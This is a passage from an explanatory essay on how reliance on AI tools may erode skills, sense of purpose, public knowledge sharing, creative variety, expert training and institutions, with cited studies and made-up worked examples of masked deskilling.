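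Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot, so the study is a poor guide to people who spend hours with one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing what makes a chatbot attractive as a companion, by varying how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user in randomised trials with 3,532 people. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the more relationship-seeking AI less and less, yet became more attached to it and more eager for AI companionship in future. A month of regular use did not clearly improve their psychological or social health.

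This is better evidence of dependence, because the researchers controlled how the AI behaved. But a month is short compared with a friendship. After four weeks, a lonely man who will use a chatbot to get through a bad winter and then join a choir could look the same as one who will still be talking to it five years later and have stopped answering invitations.

Studies of users also leave out the other people in their lives. Suppose a man tells a chatbot about his divorce instead of telling his brother. He may feel better, and the chatbot may be more patient than his brother. But his brother loses the chance to help, and with it some of the closeness that comes from being needed. That loss would not appear in any measure of the man's own loneliness, or in the safety checks that lawmakers have begun to require of companion chatbots.

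### Purpose without necessary work

Many people have found purpose without having to work. Retired people raise grandchildren, study history and run local clubs, and for centuries aristocrats who didn't need to earn a living hunted, collected and wrote. If AI gives people more time for what they care about, it could make their lives more meaningful even if their jobs become less meaningful.

Free time doesn't always have this effect. When the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, most families lost their income. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village and found that people read less. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half in two years, even though borrowing had become free. These people were poor and had not chosen to stop working, so they are a bad comparison for someone with a comfortable pension. Whether AI gives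 people time to pursue their own interests probably depends a good deal on whether it also leaves them with money and some choice about whether to work.

Games are a more direct reply to Danaher and Nyholm. Chess programs have been better than the best humans for decades, and millions of people still play. Professional Go players improved after AlphaGo. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and a stronger machine doesn't remove those obstacles. But Lee Sedol retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, saying that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. Part of the point for him was to be the best, which a stronger machine can make impossible.

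It is also hard to treat work as a game. A climber who refuses the helicopter harms nobody, but if the council officer insists on reading the files herself, the council fixes the problem about three months later and families wait longer for their flats. She can still read them for her own satisfaction, but she can no longer tell herself that the families need her to. People who get their sense of purpose from being useful would lose something a hobby can't easily replace.

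Nick Bostrom considers an extreme case of this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a world where machines do everything better than people, including much of what people now do for pleasure or for their families. He thinks people there could still have much that is worth having, such as pleasure, rich experiences and activities they value for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial goals, or take part in traditions and relationships that require them in particular, as the wedding toast requires the father.

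Bostrom's reply is most convincing for a world with no scarcity, where nobody would have to wait for a flat. It is less reassuring about the years before then, when people still need their jobs but AI does the most interesting parts of them.

### Why surveys could miss the loss

Governments and researchers often measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. Suppose the council officer answers 7 before the AI arrives. The next year she finds her job emptier and answers 6, but two years later she answers 7 again. Her answers don't show whether she has found purpose elsewhere, got used to the emptiness of her job, or lowered her standard for a good job.

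In Yin and colleagues' experiment, people who copied and pasted the AI's text rated their work as less meaningful, but their enjoyment and satisfaction with the result were up to 29% higher than those of people who wrote unaided. A manager who asked only about satisfaction would have missed the loss of meaning. When participants had to write for themselves again, their satisfaction fell to 21% below that of people who had written unaided all along. That drop might never happen in a job where the AI is always available.

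Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener (2014) compared 132 countries and found that people in richer ones were more satisfied with their lives, but people in poorer ones were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Religion seemed to explain much of the difference in meaning. These findings suggest that satisfaction and meaning can move in opposite directions, so researchers need to ask about both.

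Asking people directly about meaning doesn't remove the problem, because their answers can adapt too. Ferdman argues that people learn to value mastery of an ability by slowly developing it, so someone who has only developed it shallowly won't see what is missing. The council officer can remember finding the misdirected form herself. Her successor, who has only ever checked AI reports, might sincerely call the job meaningful.

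But we shouldn't assume that every contented answer hides a loss. If we treat unhappy workers as evidence of lost meaning and happy workers as evidence that people have adapted to losing it, no survey could count against the claim that meaning was lost. People also don't adapt to everything. Richard Lucas and colleagues (2004) followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for 15 years and found that those who lost their jobs became less satisfied with their lives. On average, their satisfaction did not fully recover even after they found new jobs. So surveys can detect at least some lasting losses, particularly when they follow the same people from before the change.

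If the officer has truly stopped missing her old work, people will disagree about whether she has lost anything. She hasn't if a good life is simply one that feels good. Wolf and Bradford would say she may have, because they think meaning and achievement also depend on what she does with her time. More data on how people feel can't settle that disagreement.

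## How could individual losses add up to weaker institutions?

A programmer runs into an error she has never seen before. She could post a question on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions, and wait an hour for a reply. Instead she asks a chatbot and has the answer in a minute. Her choice is sensible, but if she had posted the question, everyone who met the same error later could have found the answer.

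Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one making the choice. Suppose the public answer would have saved 50 later programmers ten minutes each. She saves 59 minutes, and they lose more than eight hours in total. If everyone chooses as she does, each person saves time on their own questions but can no longer find the answers that others would have posted. No single programmer can fix this by going back to posting, since her posts mostly help other people.

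The later programmers can ask the chatbot too, so the loss is small for common problems. It is larger for new ones, such as a bug in software released last week, because the chatbot's training data contain nothing useful about them. Similar losses can occur in the variety of people's ideas and the training of beginners, even if nobody who uses AI becomes less skilled.

### Fewer public answers

Activity on Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate ChatGPT's effect. María del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared the site with Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. An early version of their paper, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), estimated that ChatGPT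 had reduced weekly posts by 16%. The version published in 2024 raised the estimate to 25%, the figure that *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites.

*Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study by Burtch and colleagues in which questions on Stack Overflow fell after ChatGPT's release, while Reddit, a more general discussion site, showed no effect. The drop was therefore not simply due to people losing interest in online forums.

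A site can lose its thousandth question about sorting a list without losing any knowledge, so it matters which questions disappeared. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied more than two million questions posted between 2020 and 2025, and used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 of them. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after it, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The fall in easier questions was mostly in popular topics, where AI models had the most training data.

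People seem to be taking their easy questions to chatbots and still asking each other the hard ones, which is fairly reassuring. But these figures are shares, so if the total number of questions fell by more than about 72%, there were fewer advanced questions too, even though their share more than tripled. In their 2024 paper, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back about as much as new ones, and that the quality of posts, judged by other users' feedback, did not noticeably change. So in the first months, at least, the site was probably losing more than beginners' questions.

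Fewer public questions don't necessarily mean less shared knowledge. Programmers may share what they know elsewhere, and chatbots spread existing answers to people who would never have posted a question. If shared knowledge were declining, new problems should take longer to solve, but none of these studies measured how long that takes.

### How knowledge could collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people stop learning and society loses the knowledge that everyone relies on.

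In the model, a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, concerns the case at hand and is useless without general knowledge.

A doctor who spends an evening studying a puzzling case does it to help her patient, but she may also notice something useful to other doctors. Her contribution to general knowledge is too small to benefit her personally, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to study. If she starts using an AI system for advice about individual patients, then the better its advice is, the less she gains from studying cases herself. She studies less, and other doctors lose what she might have noticed.

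General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If *X* is this year's stock of it, next year's stock is

*X*(next) = 1 / (*c* + 1 / (*X* + *L*)),

where *L* is what people's learning adds this year and *c* is how fast the world changes. With *c* at 0.1 and a stock of 5, people have to add 5 units a year to keep the stock where it is. If they add only 2.5 units a year, it gradually falls to about 3.9.

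The stock of general knowledge would stop falling there if people kept adding 2.5 units. But learning about a particular case is less useful to someone who has less general knowledge to apply to it. So as the stock falls, people put less effort into learning, which makes the stock fall further.

The outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort when learning becomes less rewarding, which economists measure as an elasticity. If the elasticity is below 4, the stock of general knowledge settles at a lower level above zero. If it is above 4, the stock can collapse to zero. With moderately accurate AI, this happens only if society starts with too little general knowledge, but once the AI's accuracy passes a certain threshold, it happens however much society starts with.

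An elasticity of 4 means that when the reward for learning falls by 10%, people cut their effort by about a third. That seems like a strong reaction, but nobody knows the real figure. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* criticises the model for depending so heavily on it. The elasticity probably varies between fields. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to be lower where institutions require a minimum of learning, as medicine does through years of compulsory training.

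The basic model also assumes that only people can produce general knowledge. This is least plausible where a computer can check the answers, as in games or mathematical proofs. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version in which AI also adds some general knowledge. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, but more accurate AI advice still lowers it, as long as the AI can't fully replace what people would have discovered.

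Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats everyone as alike and has each generation vanish before the next arrives. Real generations overlap, so older people can pass on what they know. People also differ, and some would study diseases or debug software purely for pleasure. A fairly small number of these enthusiasts could maintain a lot of shared knowledge.

In the model, AI advice helps each user today, but beyond a certain accuracy it makes society worse off in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator could therefore improve welfare by deliberately making the advice less accurate. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* considers this politically infeasible. Few patients, for example, would accept a worse diagnosis today so that doctors know more in 2050. But the paper agrees with Acemoglu and colleagues that better ways of pooling what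 people learn would help.

The model is purely theoretical. It describes how a collapse could happen, but doesn't estimate how likely one is. The Stack Overflow data support one part of it, since people contributed less in public once AI could answer their questions. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite signs of a similar change at Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less in areas that ChatGPT covers well. But these data don't show that people are learning less overall, or that general knowledge is shrinking.

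### Better stories, less variety

In an experiment on creative writing, AI helped individuals but made the group's work less varied. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story. They randomly assigned the writers to work without AI, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

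Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1% higher on novelty and 9.0% higher on usefulness. Usefulness here meant roughly how publishable the stories were and how well they suited their readers. The least creative writers gained the most, while the most creative gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured this with embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale of 100, AI ideas made a story 0.7 to 0.9 points more similar to the average of the others in its group. That is about a tenth of the range among stories written without AI, whose scores spanned only about eight points.

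The stories could be rated more novel even though they were more alike, because each rater read only six and would hardly notice if dozens of others had a similar plot. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI but writers as a group produce a narrower range of stories.

The narrowing may be avoidable. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends the experiment by drawing ideas from ten AI personas with different creative styles. It attributes the loss of variety to writers receiving similar ideas, not to AI assistance itself. However, somebody has to arrange for the ideas to differ, and a writer who is happy with her own story has little reason to do so.

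Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested whether people who use ChatGPT keep producing similar ideas after they stop using it. For five days, 31 students used ChatGPT for creative tasks, such as thinking of unusual uses for a household object, while 30 others worked alone. Everyone worked without it on the seventh day and again about a month later. The ChatGPT users' creative advantage had largely disappeared by then, but their ideas were still more alike at the last test, with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33 for the others.

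This is suggestive but weak evidence of a lasting effect. The study was small, and the last test used a single task, finding uses for a sponge. The published results are also inconsistent. The text reports no difference in novelty after a month, while one table shows the former ChatGPT users significantly ahead.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs (2024)* reports a similar result from a randomised experiment. People who had seen AI-written strategies for coming up with ideas continued to produce ideas that were more alike, even without the AI. A strategy may well affect people for longer than a single suggestion, because they can apply it to the next task.

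It is harder to tell on real websites than in the laboratory whether people's writing is becoming more alike. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. One embedding measure rated the comments as much more alike at 150 words than at ten, although only their length had changed.

They then applied this measure to 575,000 answers on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. Answers on its technical sites seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT's release. But the same pattern appeared when they replaced the answers with random texts of similar length, so it was not evidence that people were saying the same things. Doshi and Hauser's result is less likely to be an effect of length because everyone wrote eight sentences, and Liu and Shu treat it as genuine.

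Some convergence also began before ChatGPT. With a corrected measure, Liu and Shu found that conservatives and liberals on two Reddit forums became more alike between 2019 and 2022, then stopped converging. Where AI changes how people write, it may not change what they say. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made the style more uniform but left the core content the same.

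**Why variety matters to institutions.** Nobody suffers much if two short stories have the same plot. The loss matters more when an institution combines many people's judgments and relies on their mistakes to cancel out. If each of *n* people has a typical error of *s*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the typical error of their average is

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Suppose a central bank averages 100 economists' forecasts of unemployment. Each is typically wrong by one percentage point, but their errors are unrelated, so the average is typically wrong by only 0.1 points. Then they all start consulting the same AI system. Each economist's typical error falls to 0.8 points, but their errors now have a correlation of 0.1. As a result, the average is typically wrong by about 0.26 points, more than twice as much as before, even though each economist has improved.

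These figures are made up, and the result depends on the economists' errors being independent to begin with. Real economists read the same data and learn from the same textbooks. If their errors already had a correlation of 0.3 and AI raised it to 0.4, the same individual improvement would slightly reduce the error of the average, from 0.55 points to 0.51.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, reaches a related conclusion with another theoretical model. In the model, replacing several specialised AI systems with a single global one makes people's beliefs less accurate about at least one subject. So whether people all use the same AI may matter more than whether they use AI at all.

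### Who trains the next experts?

Much professional know-how is tacit, meaning that experts can't fully put it into words. A lawyer may sense that a witness is hiding something but be unable to explain how she knows. Beginners usually pick up tacit knowledge by doing routine work beside an expert. If AI does the routine work, the expert may have no reason to have a beginner work alongside her.

*Shadow Learning* (Beane, 2019) describes how surgical trainees got less practice when operations were done with robots. In a traditional operation, the senior surgeon needs help, so a trainee does part of the work. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon can control the instruments alone, and most trainees in the study spent much of their time watching. A minority became skilled anyway, partly by practising with little supervision in ways that their hospitals did not officially approve. The robots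 were not AI systems, but AI could have the same effect in a law firm if partners no longer need juniors to draft contracts.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, shows that automation can worsen training even if no beginner loses a job. His model has as many beginners as experts, and each beginner works for one expert and ends up with that expert's skill. If every expert who takes on work needs four beginners, the best quarter of experts train everyone. If machines then take over half of the beginners' tasks, each expert needs only two, so the best half of experts train everyone and many beginners learn from a less skilled expert than before.

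Output rises at first because machines do the routine tasks better and more experts can take on work. But the next generation of experts is less skilled than it would have been, and those experts train the generation after them. Ide finds that the losses from this slower spread of skill can eventually outweigh the initial gain.

Beginners would pay to work for the best experts, but most have no savings. Banks won't lend them the money, since a bank can't inspect tacit knowledge or repossess it. They can offer only their labour, which AI has made less valuable. Experts have little reason to consider what these beginners would have gone on to earn, or whom they would have trained.

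Employers face a similar problem, because a competitor may get the benefit of training they pay for. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues (2026) of software engineers at a large company. Young engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code, but other firms were more likely to hire them away.

AI could also improve training. If it saves experts time on supervision, the best of them could run more projects and take on more beginners. AI might also pass on some know-how directly, as it seems to have done for the customer-service workers who learned from its suggested replies. Ide's basic model leaves out learning from AI, because beginners in it can learn only from the people they work for.

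The evidence on whether entry-level jobs are disappearing is disputed. Ide cites several studies in which junior workers did worse, relative to others, in occupations more exposed to AI. One, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses US payroll records. In an August 2026 update, they report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement of workers.

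But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Their data mostly cover the first two years of ChatGPT, so later effects could be larger. In the US, other causes are hard to rule out. Programming is among the jobs most exposed to AI, but technology firms also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022.

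Ide points out that training could get worse even if the number of entry-level jobs stayed the same, because beginners could end up with worse teachers. Direct evidence on who now works with whom is scarce. There are anecdotal reports of graduates going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but nobody has shown that they learn less there.

### Does AI destroy institutions?

Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, make the much broader claim in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) that the design of AI systems is incompatible with the rule of law, universities, the free press and civic life, even when nobody misuses the systems (Hendrix, 2026, *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*). They warn that without rules "the only remaining roads lead to institutional dissolution" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025, *How AI Destroys Institutions*).

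They argue that AI erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short, and isolates people from one another. The evidence for these claims varies a good deal.

The claim about expertise is the best supported. The evidence comes from the trials in which AI gave learners the answers and from the accounting firm that dropped its software. But Go players and customer-service workers improved, so the loss of expertise is not inevitable. Apart from the accounting firm, most of this evidence concerns individuals rather than institutions.

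Experiments also support part of the claim about decisions, since they show that people often accept an AI system's wrong answers. But they did not test Hartzog and Silbey's concern, which is whether an institution can still explain its decisions and answer for them. If an official refuses a woman's housing application because a system recommended refusal, and she appeals, the official may have no reasons to give her.

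Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that such failures can happen on a large scale. From 2016 the government used an automated method to estimate welfare recipients' earnings, then sent many of them demands for money they did not owe. Recipients often had to prove the government wrong. The scheme is evidence that automation can weaken accountability, though the method was simple arithmetic, not AI. It is also evidence that institutions can recover, because the government abandoned the method after legal challenges, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

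The claim about isolation has the weakest support. Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT made its heavy users lonelier, and they didn't measure whether anyone stopped voting, volunteering or going to public meetings.

Timing is another problem for the thesis. A review of the paper in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that public trust in institutions has fallen year after year. Much of that fall came before ChatGPT. In Gallup's polls, average confidence in major American institutions had already dropped to 27% by June 2022, and it was 28% in 2025. American newspapers had also lost 57% of their newsroom jobs between 2008 and 2020, according to the Pew Research Center.

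Hartzog and Silbey could reply that they also mean older AI, such as the predictive tools officials used before ChatGPT, or that AI will destroy institutions that were already weak. Either could be true, but to support it they would need to separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as newspapers losing advertising to the internet. Their prediction that institutions will dissolve therefore rests on an argument about how AI systems work, not on data.

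In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus praises the paper highly but thinks its claim is too broad, because the criticism applies to current generative AI and not to every possible kind of AI. If he is right, different designs might avoid much of the harm, as the maths tutor that gave hints did in the Turkish trial.

Institutions can also keep abilities that most of their members have lost. A hospital doesn't need every doctor to be able to find growths without AI, as long as enough of them can. It can have some doctors work without the system on certain days and cover the practice as an operating cost. Arranging this is much harder when the people who benefit are spread across many organisations. Thousands of firms rely on the answers on Stack Overflow, but none of them employs anyone to make sure programmers keep asking questions there.

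## Why do the people affected not notice?

A computer technician fixes 80 of every 100 faults that people report to her. Then her employer gives her an AI system, and she fixes 92. Her manager is pleased, and neither of them has any reason to ask how many she would now fix alone. If that number falls, the AI will make up for most of the drop.

This is masking, in which good performance with AI help hides a loss of ability. The technician's satisfaction wouldn't reveal the loss either. Similarly, Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they risked handing over too much.

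### Models of a hidden loss

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes four measures for telling whether an AI system strengthens people or replaces them. The measures are based on how well the person does a task alone (*H*), how well the AI does it alone (*A*), and how well they do it together (*T*).

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
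|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Amplification Index | (*T* − the larger of *H* and *A*) / the larger of *H* and *A* | How much better the pair does than either would alone |
| Dependency Ratio | *A* / *T* | How large the AI's solo performance is compared with the joint result |
| Human Reliance Index | 1 − *A* / *T* | What the person seems to add |
| Human Cognitive Drift Rate | Change in *H* / time passed | How fast unassisted performance is rising or falling |

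In the paper's example, an operator working alone diagnoses 70% of machine faults correctly, the AI alone 80%, and the two together 92%. This gives an amplification index of 0.15 and a dependency ratio of 0.87. But when the AI is better than the person, the first three formulas no longer depend on *H*, the person's success rate alone. If the operator's own rate fell from 70% to 30% while the joint result stayed at 92%, only the drift rate would change.

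Di Santi and Florida tried the measures on 1,000 simulated workers. A worker who did a task alone got better at it, while one who used AI learned about a fiftieth as much and lost some skill through disuse. Workers who delegated everything ended up with very little skill, but their output matched the AI's. These results follow fairly directly from the simulation's assumptions, and Di Santi and Florida present them as a test of their measures, not as evidence about people.

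At the end of the simulation, the drift rate was almost exactly zero, even for the workers who had delegated everything, presumably because they had little skill left to lose. A company that started measuring drift several years after adopting AI could likewise find a rate near zero and wrongly conclude that nothing was wrong.

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, model two kinds of ability. Fluid intelligence (*X*) is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence (*Y*) is the knowledge and skill a person has built up. Without AI, they change at these rates:

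d*X*/d*t* = *m*₁ + *b*₁*X* + *c*₁*Y*

d*Y*/d*t* = *m*₂ + *b*₂*Y* + *c*₂*X*

The *m* terms are constant inputs. The *b* terms are negative, so each ability tends to fade, and the *c* terms are positive, so each ability helps the other grow. AI can change any of the *b* and *c* terms, and a more capable AI changes them more.

Suppose AI makes reasoning fade faster, by up to a proportion *n* of the normal rate, but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge, by up to a proportion *p*. If *p* is smaller than *n*, both abilities end up lower than they would have been without AI. If *p* is more than about 1.9 times *n*, both end up higher. In between, knowledge ends up higher and reasoning lower. For example, if *n* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.7, knowledge ends up about three points higher on an IQ-style scale and reasoning about two points lower. Someone in this position might feel sharper than ever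 because she knew more, and she would also score higher on a test of knowledge.

In other versions of the model, AI weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge so much that knowledge no longer has a stable level. But nobody has measured *n* or *p*, and Jolakoski and colleagues varied the AI's effects instead of estimating them from data. The model therefore can't predict which outcome is likely. It does show that people's performance in the first few months doesn't determine how they will do in the long run.

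*The Comfort Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a much simpler model. Each day, people lose a share *d* of a skill by delegating and regain a share *g* of what they have lost by practising, so the skill settles at *g* / (*g* + *d*) of its peak. If *d* is 3% and *g* is 1%, it settles at a quarter of its peak. These rates look far too fast, since at 3% a day a person who stopped practising would lose half of the skill in 23 days.

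### A worked example

The technician's case can illustrate masking in numbers. All of the figures here are made up.

She starts by fixing a share *s* = 0.80 of faults on her own. The AI fixes 0.95 of the faults it handles, and it takes a share *a* = 0.8 of them, chosen at random. Each week, her own success rate changes by

0.10(1 − *a*)(1 − *s*) − 0.02*as*.

The first part is learning, which is faster if she handles more faults herself and has more left to learn. The second part is forgetting, which is faster if the AI does more of the work. Her output, the share of all faults that get fixed, is 0.95*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*.

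| | Her success rate alone | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 80% | 80% |
| When the AI arrives | 80% | 92% |
| After 19 weeks | 68% | 90% |
| After a year | 59% | 88% |
| In the long run | 56% | 87% |

She gets halfway to her long-run level in about 19 weeks, but her output falls by less than 0.2 percentage points a week and never drops back to where it began. If she deals with 50 faults a week, chance alone would typically move her weekly results by about four points, so she couldn't see the trend from one week to the next. A manager with good records might notice the fall from 92% to 87% after a year or so, but could easily attribute it to harder faults.

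The result depends heavily on how fast she forgets. If she forgot 0.6% a week instead of 2%, her skill wouldn't fall. Her skill would rise if the AI took less than about 56% of the faults. At an even split, she would end up able to fix 83% of faults alone. The formula also leaves out anything she might learn from faults the AI fixes. If each of those taught her more than about 55% as much as fixing it herself, she would improve, as the customer-service workers who followed an AI's suggestions seem to have done.

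Masking also requires a good AI. If the AI fixed less than about 86% of the faults it took on, output would eventually fall below the original 80%, and somebody would probably notice. A mediocre system may be safer than an excellent one in this respect.

The formula also unrealistically lets practice raise the technician's skill to 100%. Without the AI, she would keep improving and within eight weeks would produce more than she does with it. The masking doesn't depend on this assumption. If practice could take her no higher than the 80% she started with, her skill would fall to 44% with the AI, while her output would settle at 85%. For a beginner, though, missing that improvement could amount to never-skilling.

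### Misjudging one's own ability

The technician might still realise that she is getting worse, but this is hard because people are poor judges of their own performance.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. In their second experiment, 245 people who used ChatGPT solved 13.3 on average but thought they had solved 17.1. That is a large overestimate, particularly as the researchers had promised a bonus for accurate guesses.

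But the 207 people who worked without AI solved 9.7 and thought they had solved 13.6, also an overestimate of almost four. In this simple comparison, AI raised scores without making people worse at estimating them. For their first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model to compare 246 ChatGPT users with people from an earlier study who had no AI, and found a stronger bias among the ChatGPT users. That comparison is weaker because the two studies recruited people separately and only one involved AI.

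These guesses were about assisted performance. What people think they could do alone matters more for masking, and the first experiment has some evidence on this. Before starting, participants guessed that they would solve 11.6 problems without AI, and after 20 problems with ChatGPT they still guessed 11.6. People in the earlier study had solved 9.5. So the ChatGPT users probably overrated themselves somewhat, but using ChatGPT for an hour or less didn't make them overrate themselves more.

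Participants seem to have overrated ChatGPT more than themselves. On average, they thought it would have solved nearly 18 problems alone, though a few impossible estimates above 20 must have inflated this figure. It solved 13.7, so some of their apparent overconfidence was misplaced trust in ChatGPT. They could also barely tell which of their answers were wrong, since their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong.

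Knowing about AI apparently doesn't protect people from overestimating their performance when they use it. In the study described in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people with more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more. The correlation was only 0.21, though, and the other two parts of the AI literacy questionnaire had no significant link with overestimation. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, therefore overstates the result in saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

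Experiments on web search give better evidence that people take a tool's knowledge for their own. In *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (2021), Adrian Ward reports experiments in which people answered general knowledge questions with or without Google. Those who had used Google became more confident in their own memory and predicted that they would do better on a later quiz without Google.

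AI could cause the same confusion, and its tone might add to it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI system expressed. The effect continued after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback only reduced it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) suggests that instant, fluent answers also contribute by removing the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check whether they understand. That review looked only for negative effects, so it can't establish how common this is.

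Evidence is mixed on whether people who have used AI overestimate how well they then work without it. In the Turkish mathematics trial, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did not realise that they had done worse on the test. But in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 adults practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant, and then took a test alone. On average, every group underestimated its score, with no significant difference between people who had used AI and people who hadn't. Overconfidence is therefore not inevitable, though fractions may be a special case, since many adults expect to be bad at them.

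Maier and colleagues also told some participants, between problems, how much help they had been requesting and what this meant for their learning. Participants who got this feedback were less likely to ask for complete answers, and they did better on the test. Based on the published odds ratio, if other participants asked for complete answers on half of the problems, those with feedback would ask on about a third. Offering points for using less help made no detectable difference. Perhaps people had not realised how much practice they were giving up, but the feedback could also have worked by making them feel watched.

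People may not know how much they use AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that participants used AI on simple tasks more often than people predicted, with no sign that it saved them time or effort. In the worked example, a technician who thought the AI handled half of the faults would expect her skills to improve slightly, but if it actually handled 80%, they would decline.

Programmers have similarly misjudged how AI affects their speed. *Cognitive Debt* cites a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may no longer occur, but the developers were wrong about work they had just finished.

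Fernandes and colleagues found much the same overestimation without AI, so none of this shows that AI generally makes people more conceited. The bigger problem is that AI removes the failures that would correct an inflated opinion. A technician who overrates herself and works alone finds out when she can't fix something, but she may not find out if the AI helps her fix it. Koch similarly argues that pupils who lean on a chatbot lose some skill and also any sign of how much they have lost.

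### When each generation starts from a lower level

Individuals overlook a loss because they misjudge themselves. An organisation can overlook one because the people who remember how things were have left.

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome". He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures decline from there. Stocks are lower when the next generation starts, and it takes that lower level as normal. A stock can shrink enormously over a century without any generation seeing more than a moderate fall.

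Later research supports him. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest. In Florida, Loren McClenachan (2009) estimated the size of fish from photographs of tourists with their catch. The average weight fell from about 20 kg in 1956 to 2.3 kg in 2007, but tourists still posed proudly with their fish.

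The same thing could happen with AI, and faster. If a fifth of a company's technicians leave each year, only about a third of those who worked there before the AI will remain after five years. Their replacements will have seen only assisted work. If one of them can fix half of all faults without the AI, neither she nor a manager who joined the same year has any reason to think this is low. This applies especially to never-skilling, because people who never learned a skill can't remember being better at it.

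The analogy also fails because the Florida catch shrank, so anyone who kept the photographs could see the decline. With AI, the visible results may improve throughout, and even a complete record of output would then show nothing wrong. To detect a decline, the company would need to have recorded what its staff could do without AI.

However, a company can recreate some of the old conditions, which is impossible for the sea of 1956. A manager can switch off the AI and see what people do, but she would still need a baseline to compare the results with.

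The past is also a less obvious standard for judging skills than for judging fish stocks. Most people would agree that a nearly empty sea is worse than a full one, but losing some skills, such as extracting square roots by hand, matters little.

### Harm without an event

Another comparison is slow violence, which Rob Nixon, a scholar of literature and the environment, defines in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011) as "a violence of delayed destruction that is dispersed across time and space". His examples include toxic waste, radiation and climate change. Such harms kill people, but they rarely produce a dramatic event for the news to cover, and they can take longer than any politician's term in office. By the time people fall ill, the company responsible may no longer exist.

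Some of this fits AI. A health minister who paid now for extra training to maintain doctors' skills without AI would probably leave office before it made a visible difference. The burden may also fall on people who didn't choose it. A patient has no say in whether her doctor keeps practising those skills, and a warehouse worker usually can't refuse the AI software used at work.

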